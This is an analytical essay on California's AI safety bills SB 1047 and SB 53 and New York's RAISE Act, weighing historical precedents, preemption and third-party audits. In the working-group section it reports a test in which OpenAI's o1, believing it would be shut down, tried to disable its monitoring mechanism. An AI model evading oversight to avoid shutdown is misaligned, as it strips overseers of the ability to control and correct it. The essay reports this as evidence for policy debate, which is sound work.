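Wiener said the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz read the draft differently. According to Kohler, the final bill limits the duty to models "controlled by the developer".

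Lofgren also worried that developers would stop publishing their models if they could be held responsible for other people's misuse, and better wording could not have removed that worry. She cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring them. Yoshua Bengio (2024) replied that he had supported open source all his life but didn't think it was good in every circumstance. The two disagreed about how likely a disaster was, and neither position resolves the other's concern.

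Andreessen Horowitz also drew a precedent from financial regulation. It predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, and that officials would learn little from the lists. It cited research on companies' financial disclosures which found that, beyond a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This objection applies to SB 53 at least as much as to SB 1047, because SB 53 relies heavily on published documents.

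### Motors, blenders and bombs

Ng distinguished a technology, such as an electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would close or make motors too small to be useful. There might then be fewer guided bombs, but there would also be no blenders. He argued that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and concluded that lawmakers should regulate what people build with AI, as the US Senate had done that July by passing a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography.

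The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, replied that we take liability for granted with cars, airplanes and medicine. Bengio mentioned cars, electrical appliances and building codes. These replies miss Ng's point, because their examples all concern finished products, and he does not object to regulating finished products such as blenders.

A better reply is to ask how much work the misuser still has to do. Someone who buys a motor has to design the bomb himself, but SB 1047 was aimed at a model that would supply the design, so the dangerous part would come from the general-purpose component. Governments do regulate some such components. Many restrict sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bombers have used, although nearly all its buyers are farmers. A rule that covered only uses of the fertilizer would be useless against bombers,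 who don't seek permission to make bombs.

Ng's imagined motor law was also harsher than the bill. It would punish manufacturers no matter what precautions they had taken, whereas the final version of SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care and excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

Much of this depends on Lofgren's question about evidence. Ng's comparison to motors holds if frontier models give a would-be attacker little more than a search engine does, but not if they can stand in for an expert. Ng noted that nobody knew how to stop people from removing the safety training from an open model, and that users could trick closed models into giving harmful answers. He took this as proof that the bill demanded the impossible, but a supporter could take the same facts as a reason to find out what a model can do before releasing it.

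Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that applying the bill's safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry would be overkill. That would be true of a model that could only write poetry, but nobody spends $100 million on such a model. The models at issue can write poems and also answer questions about viruses.

Not all opponents accepted Ng's alternative. Dean Ball, the analyst who later suggested splitting up the bill, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that rules about "high-stakes" uses tend to expand to cover everything. He pointed out that American policymakers count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure. A law on applications could easily reach far more businesses than a law on a handful of developers.

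### The early internet and Europe

The early commercial internet is probably the opponents' best historical case, because its rules really were light and the industry thrived. Sumability's *California at crossroads on AI regulation*, an unsigned summary of an op-ed against new California AI bills, attributes American dominance to regulators' restraint and says that stricter European rules stunted companies there. Andreessen Horowitz claimed more broadly that American technology companies had succeeded because the law let them research and publish freely until they put a product in front of consumers.

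It is hard to say how much the rules contributed. American companies also had more venture capital and a huge home market with a single language. Congress also intervened in their favor in 1996 by passing Section 230, which protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Ng wanted something close to this for AI developers. Social media companies grew up under the same protection, so both sides were citing the same history, with Wiener and Olle focusing on the harm to teenagers and opponents on the growth of the companies.

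Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz also noted that Meta had decided in July 2024 not to release its multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the European Union. That is evidence that a company will withhold a product from a place whose rules it dislikes. Andreessen Horowitz added that Apple had held back AI features there, but Apple was objecting to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Fortune reported that Wiener called the threat to leave California a "tired argument", since the bill would cover any company offering its services to Californians. A developer would have had to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid it.

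### The Red Flag Act

The Locomotive Act of 1865, usually called the Red Flag Act, required every self-propelled vehicle on British roads to have a crew of at least three, one of whom walked sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was 4 miles per hour on open roads and 2 in towns. Parliament wrote the Act with steam engines of up to fourteen tons in mind, which frightened horses and had already been involved in fatal accidents. Railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade feared the competition and lobbied for strict limits. The same rules applied to the much lighter motor cars that came later, until Parliament abolished the flag and raised the limit to 14 miles per hour in 1896. Since the veto of SB 1047, legal scholars have compared the bill with the Act.

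Since the 1890s, critics have claimed that the Act made Britain lose its lead in cars. Historians disagree about how much it mattered. It probably did hurt Britain's first car makers, but lasting damage is much harder to show. Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, so the Act can have held back petrol cars for ten years at most. Britain's early lead was in steam carriages, and most of those businesses had failed by the 1840s because of heavy road tolls and competition from the railways. France was the leading car producer at the turn of the century, and the United States overtook it around 1905, nearly a decade after Britain had abolished the flag requirement. By 1913 British factories were making more cars than German ones.

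The red flag law is also a poor example of acting on unproven fears, because people had already died. It better illustrates a rule that prescribes one method. Little in SB 1047 was as specific as requiring a man to walk with a flag, since developers would have written their own safety frameworks. The shutdown requirement came closest. Unlike the flag requirement, a duty to report accidents would not have slowed cars.

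### Nuclear power

Opponents could have relied more on the example of nuclear power, which Bores had brought into the debate with his ball of uranium. The usual claim is that American regulators made reactors too expensive to build.

The nuclear power industry was able to start despite early regulation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required private companies to get a federal license to build and run a reactor, and by the mid-1970s utilities had ordered more than 200. In 1957, the government also helped the industry by capping companies' liability for accidents.

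Reactor orders then fell from about forty in 1973 to a handful in 1975. Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors, about forty of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Much of the cause was economic. After the 1973 oil shock, demand for electricity grew far more slowly than utilities had forecast, and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took a decade to finish.

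Regulation made this worse. During the 1970s federal regulators kept adding requirements, some for plants that were already half built, so crews had to redo finished work. Estimates of the rules' share of the cost increase vary widely, partly because poor management caused the same kinds of delay. The requirements added after 1979 followed an accident, so they support Bores's warning about what a catastrophe does to an industry more than they support the opponents' case.

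The expensive mistake was changing the rules during long construction projects. AI developers are less exposed to this risk because they train a model in months and can rewrite a safety framework without rebuilding anything. They would still lose time to rivals if a new rule delayed a release.

### Bad drafting and early rules

Many complaints about SB 1047 concerned its wording. A letter organized by the startup incubator Y Combinator said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. That was an exaggeration, since perjury requires a willful falsehood, but the underlying complaint was reasonable because the draft made developers swear to uncertain predictions. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the Foundation for American Innovation,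 a think tank, complaining of a "chillingly vague enforcement regime". R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that an early draft would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

The legislature dealt with most of these before the final vote:

| Objection to the wording | Who raised it | In the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | No criminal penalty |
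| "Reasonable assurance" is too vague | Andreessen Horowitz | "Reasonable care" |
| Developers must guarantee against misuse | R Street Institute's coalition | No such guarantee |
| Shutdown duty reaches published models | Li, Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz | Only models the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning covered at any cost | Andreessen Horowitz | Only above $10 million |
| New agency with wide discretion | Andreessen Horowitz | Frontier Model Division removed, nine-member board kept |

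Ng acknowledged that some of the revisions had made the bill "less bad", but he still opposed it because he objected to regulating models at all. That objection applies equally to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which also use the computing power spent on training to determine which models they cover. Lofgren's argument that the evidence was too thin would apply to any law that required precautions in advance, though with less force to one that mainly required disclosure. Yet the companies' milder response to SB 53 suggests that many of them had opposed SB 1047 because of how much it required.

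OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, such as help with biological weapons. That objection would apply to any state law. Wiener agreed that these risks were a federal responsibility. According to Kohler, he said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own, but he didn't expect Congress to pass one.

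## The governor's position: the 2024 veto and the California Report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although he agreed with its supporters about timing. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action," he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought states should not deal with national security risks. He wanted companies to adopt safety protocols and "bad actors" to face clear and enforceable consequences.

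The governor wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even when it did something trivial. And he would not accept a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but he seems to have meant a study, based on measurements, of how fast models are improving and what they will be able to do next.

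Newsom cited no earlier industry in his veto message, so he used neither side's precedents. He did not object to the yearly audits, the incident reports or the whistleblower section, and he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only when describing the bill. His message is therefore poor evidence that he opposed independent oversight as such, though it doesn't show that he wanted it either.

### Whether his reasons fit together

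In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener summed up the governor's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

Newsom's refusal to wait for a catastrophe is compatible with his demand for evidence. An engineer can find cracks in a dam long before it bursts, and Newsom could reasonably ask for similar evidence about AI. But in 2024 the developers held most of the measurements of what their newest models could do. SB 1047's testing and audit duties would have put many of those measurements on record, so by vetoing the bill he gave up a good source of the analysis he said he needed. In his defense, the bill also banned unreasonably risky releases, and a state needs better evidence to ban something than to require information about it. He may have wanted the information requirements without the ban, which is roughly what he signed a year later.

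Newsom's complaint that SB 1047's thresholds covered too few models is harder to defend, because the obvious remedy is to cover more. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom would have signed a wider bill, since only weeks earlier Newsom had expressed concern about SB 1047's "chilling effect". The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted, blamed lobbyists. Neither could prove Newsom's motives, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that Dean Ball thought at least part of the veto message was sincere.

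The complaint makes sense if danger depends mostly on how people use a model, because a law based on size would then miss small models that help run hospitals or power grids and burden large ones that answer customers' questions. This is a reasonable way to think about the mistakes an ordinary business might make, but it doesn't suit the harms in SB 1047, for the same reason that a rule on the uses of fertilizer wouldn't stop bombers. Mowshowitz also pointed out that developers have little control over what people do with a capable model after its release.

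SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is the best reason to doubt that thresholds decided the 2024 veto. It also applies by size, with the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and a revenue test for its heavier duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large enough for the heavier duties. The legislature conceded Newsom's point in SB 53 itself, finding that models from smaller companies might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law. Newsom therefore accepted in 2025 a gap that had contributed to his veto in 2024, leaving it to be fixed later. If he did so because SB 53's duties were lighter, then the weight of the duties was the real issue.

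### The working group and its idea of evidence

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on new guardrails, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Their task included the "trajectory analysis" that he had found missing. Li had published her opinion piece against SB 1047 less than two months earlier. She led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 sets of comments. Bengio, a supporter of SB 1047, was among the draft's reviewers. The final version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared on 17 June. The group declined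 to argue for or against any particular bill.

The group started from the International AI Safety Report, which had described an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late, particularly if the abilities of AI models jump suddenly. Bommasani and colleagues responded by proposing "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules designed mainly to produce information, through public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and reports of things that go wrong.

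A state that follows this advice is still partly waiting, but it learns something in the meantime and loses fairly little if the danger was exaggerated. The advice gives much less protection if the sudden jump comes soon.

Newsom got little trajectory analysis from the group. It reported that experts disagreed about whether models would improve slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was partial evidence for each view. It also collected warnings that had appeared since the veto, including those from OpenAI and Google that figured in the debate over the later bills. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. In one set of tests, when OpenAI's o1 was led to believe it would be shut down, it tried to disable the mechanism monitoring it 5 percent of the time. These warnings were good reasons to take the problem more seriously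 than in 2024, but they were not a forecast.

The group instead argued that lawmakers should count theoretical prediction, simulation and comparison with historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. It wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would cause extensive harm. It also advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines.

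The atomic bomb is an easier case than AI because physicists could predict its effect from a well-tested theory of fission, and they still tested one in the New Mexico desert before anyone used one in war. The group admitted that researchers have no comparable science for measuring what AI models can do. Historical comparison is also weak because the choice of cases largely determines the lesson. The group tried to limit this problem by concentrating on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome and by using sources written at the time. These methods help against hindsight, but they don't stop anyone from picking cases that agree with one another.

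The wider definition also makes the veto look worse, because the group now counted as evidence the companies' own tests and the expert predictions that SB 1047's supporters had relied on. Newsom could no longer easily say that there was no evidence for the bill, though he could still say that the evidence didn't justify its particular duties.

### Three warnings and three successes

The group told six historical stories, three of them at length. It used each to support a different kind of policy.

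| Case | What happened | What the working group recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Early internet | Designers left known security weaknesses in place | Assess risks early and build safety into designs |
| Tobacco | Companies hid research on a disease that develops over decades | Public disclosure and independent verification |
| Oil and climate | Companies' private forecasts contradicted their public statements | Outside risk assessment, with simulations as evidence |
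| Pesticides | Regulators limited harm without ruining farming | Combine help for good practice with fines, and revise the rules |
| Building codes | Detailed rules made buildings safer and construction continued | Clear standards |
| Seat belts | A required device saved lives without making cars less useful | Safety rules that leave the main use of a product intact |

In the internet case, few people acted on the early warnings. A 1976 article listed 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. He apparently only wanted to count the machines on the internet, but he couldn't stop the worm, and within a day it had infected 5 to 10 percent of them. He became the first person convicted under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The group concluded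 that by the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were locked in and the "policy window", the period in which lawmakers had a good chance of fixing them, had closed.

The worm is a poorer example of a locked-in flaw than it looks, because it got into machines through bugs in a few programs and by guessing bad passwords, and administrators closed those holes within days. Email is a better example, since its original rules let any sender claim any address. The group also didn't mention that the Defense Department agency behind the early internet responded to the worm within weeks by funding a center to receive reports of security incidents. The group was imprecise about cost as well, putting it at "millions of dollars annually" and then putting consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. It is hard to say what a regulator should have required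 in the 1970s, since the group credited the same early designs with the internet's enormous benefits. I find the general point about early choices believable, but a legislature can't learn from this story which choices to force.

The tobacco companies hid their research and paid to spread doubt about the harm of smoking, but the public evidence was already strong. Scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and the Surgeon General did so formally in 1964. The government responded with a single line on cigarette packs from 1966, warning only that smoking "may be hazardous". Disclosing the companies' research would probably have ended the pretense of doubt sooner, but officials had enough information to demand a stronger warning and didn't. The group partly accepted this when it wrote that transparency alone is insufficient.

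The disclosure eventually came through the courts. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, and the California Report estimated their payments over the first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion. It cited the settlement as a reason for companies to welcome transparency, since those that publish sound safety practices should have less to fear from lawsuits.

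The oil companies also knew more than they admitted. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980 the API published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after a Stanford engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues later found that 63 to 83 percent of the warming projections by Exxon's own scientists were accurate.

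The group concluded that outside assessment could have given policymakers what they needed, but policymakers already had quite a lot of it. President Johnson's science advisers warned about carbon dioxide in 1965, and in 1979 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling it would warm the planet by about 3°C. The group noted that Exxon's findings matched those of independent academics. This case shows that governments may do little even when independent assessment is correct and public.

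The climate comparison works better as an argument for simulation, because the models did predict the warming. But climate modelers have well-understood physics and a long temperature record to check their work against. The AI tests that the group cited, such as the one with o1, put a model in a contrived situation and record what it does, and the group said that probably none of its examples demonstrated an immediate risk. The group also cited the Stern Review, a British government study, which estimated that ignoring climate change would cost at least 5 percent of GDP a year and that preventing it would cost about 1 percent. That result depends heavily on how much weight Stern gave to future generations, which economists have argued about ever since.

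### Does the choice of cases favor disclosure?

In the tobacco and oil cases, companies hid harms that developed slowly, and disclosure and outside checks can address that kind of wrong. The Morris worm was the only sudden accident among the main cases, and the group used it to argue for early planning. The group discussed no reactor accident, drug disaster or plane crash, and it mentioned aviation mainly as a model for reporting incidents.

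Sudden accidents would have raised a different question, because investigators often find a fault that the company had missed or misjudged. Disclosure isn't enough in those cases. Someone else has to inspect the product and have the authority to delay it. The group made a similar point about AI, writing that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". That point supports outside evaluation of AI better than anything in the tobacco or oil story does.

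The three successes also point away from disclosure, since each involved a license, an inspection or a required device. The group did not discuss this. The Environmental Protection Agency licenses pesticides through a registration process, in which it reviews studies of a product's toxicity before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States. Builders need permits, and inspectors check their work against precise rules, such as the maximum stair height of 7.5 inches that the group cited. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt, and the group cited an estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year. The group's advice on AI, however, came mostly from the examples of concealment.

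The successes, too, all came after people had been hurt. California largely stopped constructing new unreinforced masonry buildings after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake killed more than a hundred people. The group described building codes as the product of "significant trial and error", a method that Newsom and Wiener both thought too dangerous for AI.

Still, the group's advice to prefer disclosure for now is sensible for a reason that doesn't depend on history. A building inspector can measure a stair, but no comparable test exists for an AI model, as Lofgren pointed out in 2024. Several commenters on the draft said that evaluators lacked standards and often couldn't get access to the models. Its case would have been more convincing if the group had explained why pesticide-style licensing did not suit AI, beyond noting that farms and buildings stay in one place while software crosses borders.

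Other comments concerned the comparison with tobacco and oil. Some people wrote that AI companies are more open than those industries ever were, because they publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and in some cases release the models' weights. The group itself wrote that it did not mean to suggest that the motives of AI companies "match those of the case study actors", and it noted that many of the companies had published safety frameworks.

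The evidence on openness is mixed. The group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they made public. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of their models in use. Unlike the tobacco companies, the developers had warned the public about their own products, but they disclosed much less about what happened once people were using them. If their motives differ from those of the tobacco and oil companies, the older cases show what a company can do when it has strong reasons to hide something, but they are weak evidence of how likely AI developers are to do it. A legislature can reasonably write a rule with the worst company in mind, but it then needs some other reason to think that such a company exists or soon will.

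The commenters' best point was that the cases included no failures of policy. The group described governments that did too little and governments that regulated well, but gave no example of a rule that did serious damage. Opponents of SB 1047 could have supplied some, such as the cost of rebuilding half-finished nuclear plants. The group reported the criticism, but the changes it listed for the final version did not include a case of harmful regulation.

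### What SB 53 kept

The legislature wrote much of the group's executive summary into the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. It found that the group had recommended "sound principles" and adopted several almost word for word, including the balance between benefits and risks, the value of a "transparent evidence environment" and the use of incident reports to monitor AI after its release. The findings name none of the six historical cases, but one echoes the oil case by mentioning that companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts". The lawmakers left out the oil companies' deceit and concluded only that public trust would benefit from more access to information.

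What SB 53 leaves out of the group's advice matters more than what it keeps. The group had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but SB 53 lists only the first and last. The group had also recommended transparency as part of a "trust-but-verify approach", and the legislature kept the sentence without that phrase. The law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. A year later Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for outside assessments. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, traced the bill to the same advice.

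SB 53 only partly follows the group's advice on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against using computing power alone, and against general measures of a company's size, because a small developer such as DeepSeek can build an influential model. The legislature combined the two measures. It also ordered the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer, all of which come from the group's report. The department can only recommend updates, so changing the definitions still requires a new law.

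Newsom described SB 53 generously when he signed it. In his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he told the Senate it would establish state-level oversight of advanced AI and help California respond to critical safety incidents. He also presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But the California State Assembly's analysts had called the bill "very light-touch", and its text supports that description. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and can pass them on, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or stop a release.

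Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were more careful, saying in the same announcement that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify". That seems right to me, though the law moved much further towards trust than towards verification.

### Cigarette labels and federal preemption

The group drew another lesson from tobacco about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. When Congress required the mild warning on cigarette packs, it also barred states from requiring any other health statement there. The group mentioned a proposal in South Dakota to put a skull and crossbones on every pack. In its view, weak federal rules had displaced stronger state efforts. It still wanted states to leave room for a federal law that offered people comparable protection.

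SB 53 fits that advice. The Office of Emergency Services can let a developer meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. California's lawmakers did not object to preemption in principle, since SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws since before SB 53 passed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March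 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

None of this is a statute, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration can't override state law by itself. It can still pressure states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

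The proposal that matters most for frontier models came from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their draft in June, and they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The act uses SB 53's computing threshold and would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws to AI developers. The word "new" might exempt existing laws, but a state that wanted to add an audit duty to a law like SB 53 would have to wait.

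Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, and any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress on 22 November to handle national risks and leave states room to govern AI use in areas they already oversee. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

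The industry mainly argues for consistent rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December that companies needed a single national approach and that conflicting state rules hurt small firms most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who said in response to the three-year limit on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers has a point about conflicting rules in general, but it applies less to the two frontier laws because New York copied California's definitions.

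The history of cigarette labels supports a federal floor and gives no reason to oppose federal law altogether. The working group left out a part of that history that is relevant to the three-year proposal. The 1965 law's temporary limits on regulating cigarette advertising expired in mid-1969. The following spring, Congress replaced them with a broader ban on state advertising rules based on smoking and health, with no end date. States didn't regain part of that power until 2009.

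## Do the precedents support mandatory third-party audits?

In the "trust but verify" approach, verification mostly meant third-party audits. SB 1047 required one every year, SB 53 did until two weeks before the legislature passed it, and the RAISE Act did when Bores introduced it. The laws California and New York enacted leave out the requirement. Other industries have long relied on outside auditors, with mixed results. How far their experience applies to AI depends on what the auditors would have checked and who would have hired them.

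### What the auditors would have checked

The Assembly added an audit requirement to SB 1047. Amendments in the privacy committee would have started the audits in 2028, according to the California State Assembly's analysts, but the final text moved the date up to January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required each developer to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with all of the bill's main safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. The auditor could read unredacted documents and had to list any violations and assess whether the managers responsible for safety had real authority. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general could request the unredacted version.

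SB 53's auditor had a smaller job. Under the clause reproduced in Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, the auditor was to assess whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety framework and whether any part of the framework was too vague to tell. Checking for vagueness was a good idea, because a company could otherwise escape the audit by writing nothing specific enough to break. But the clause did not require the auditor to assess whether the framework was any good.

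Suppose a framework says that the developer will test each new model for help with making pathogens, and that two executives must approve the results before release. An auditor can check that the tests took place, that somebody recorded the results and that both executives signed. Whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model is a scientific question, and neither bill required the auditor to run its own tests. SB 1047 came closer to requiring a judgment on that question, since an auditor would struggle to decide whether a company took reasonable care without some view of how good its tests were.

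Developers also hire outside specialists to probe their models before release. These contractors are easily confused with auditors, but the developer sets their questions and can limit what they see, how long they work and what they publish. The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose those limits. An auditor works on questions set by statute, has a right to the records and can face a penalty for lying about them.

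The California Report defined outside evaluation more strictly, as free of "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers," and put paid contractors in a separate category. By that standard, the auditors in both bills would not quite have been third parties, because the developer chose and paid them.

### How the duty disappeared

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audit to SB 53 in July 2025 with Wiener's agreement, and an analysis for the Assembly Committee on Appropriations still mentioned auditing requirements on 20 August. On 29 August the appropriations committee announced its decisions on its suspense file, a list of bills that would cost the state money. The committee makes these decisions in private, and CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), shows the chair, Buffy Wicks,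 announcing them for 261 bills in about a sentence each. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported the next week that the audit was gone, and the privacy committee's summary of the 2 September version doesn't mention it.

Nobody has publicly explained why. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had also talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. In mid-September he said he couldn't remember many of the details, and his staff said they were unable to answer when the Public Press asked who had been involved in individual edits.

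The audit requirement was probably not cut to save the state money, although a committee whose job is to limit state spending seems to have removed it. Developers would have paid for the audits, and the attorney general would only have received summaries and reported on them once a year. The opposition letters in Bennett's analysis don't explain the deletion, because Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce were writing about a version that did not yet contain the audit. Industry pressure is the most plausible explanation, perhaps along with the risk of a veto from a governor who had already vetoed one bill, but no published evidence ties the deletion to a particular person or company.

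When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill implements "trust but verify" through "disclosure requirements". That is partly true, since outsiders can compare a company's published framework with the conduct they can see. But most of the conduct that matters happens inside the company. Transformer pointed out that without the audit, a developer that broke its own rules would probably be caught only if an employee spoke up.

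Sources disagree about whether the RAISE Act included an audit requirement when it became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* listed a yearly independent audit among developers' duties when Hochul signed the act in December 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says lawmakers had already removed the requirement in an earlier amendment. The text of the bill supports MultiState. The version both houses passed in June 2025, reproduced by AGORA, contains no audit requirement, and neither does the replacement Hochul signed in March 2026. The law firm's summary seems to have mixed several versions, because it also combines the June bill's $100 million spending threshold with the $1 million penalty Hochul negotiated in December.

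Bennett made the same mistake in July 2025, when he told the Assembly committee that New York's passage of an audit requirement showed how important auditing might be. New York's legislators had already dropped that requirement. Bennett was probably reading an old version of the RAISE Act, because he also said it had a whistleblower section, which MultiState says an earlier amendment had removed as well.

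### The case for outside assessment

The California Report argued for outside evaluation because thousands of people are willing to look for flaws in AI models, far more than any company employs. These outsiders come from more countries and professions than the developers' staff, so they notice different problems, and they have no financial reason to play down what they find. The report added that companies will compete to look careful once outsiders publicly verify their safety practices.

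Of the three strengths, an annual audit offers only independence. One firm visiting once a year doesn't bring thousands of people or much variety. Those would come from giving many researchers access to the models. The report also argued for outsiders to assess risk, while the committee's clause had outsiders assess compliance. Bennett quoted the report's argument at length and then presented the clause as carrying it out, without explaining the change.

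The change helps with the main objection to audits, that AI auditors had neither standards nor experience. That objection is strong when an auditor must decide whether a model is dangerous, since there is no agreed way to measure that danger, but much weaker when the auditor only checks whether a company ran the tests it promised to run. Any competent compliance firm could do a lot of that checking with help from a few specialists, and the clause required the auditor to have both kinds of expertise. However, the public learns less from this easier audit.

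The committee's answer to the objection was to delay audits until 2030, leaving four years for an auditing industry to develop. Bennett argued that government should help create useful markets that don't arise by themselves. A legal deadline probably would attract auditors, because it guarantees them customers. But waiting until 2030 makes less sense if the danger could arrive suddenly. The legislature could have required simple compliance audits early and added harder ones later.

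Bennett also appealed to common sense, writing that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams. The comparison is a good argument for using an outside auditor, but under SB 53's version, the developer would have written the standards it was audited against and hired the auditor.

### Financial audits before and after Enron

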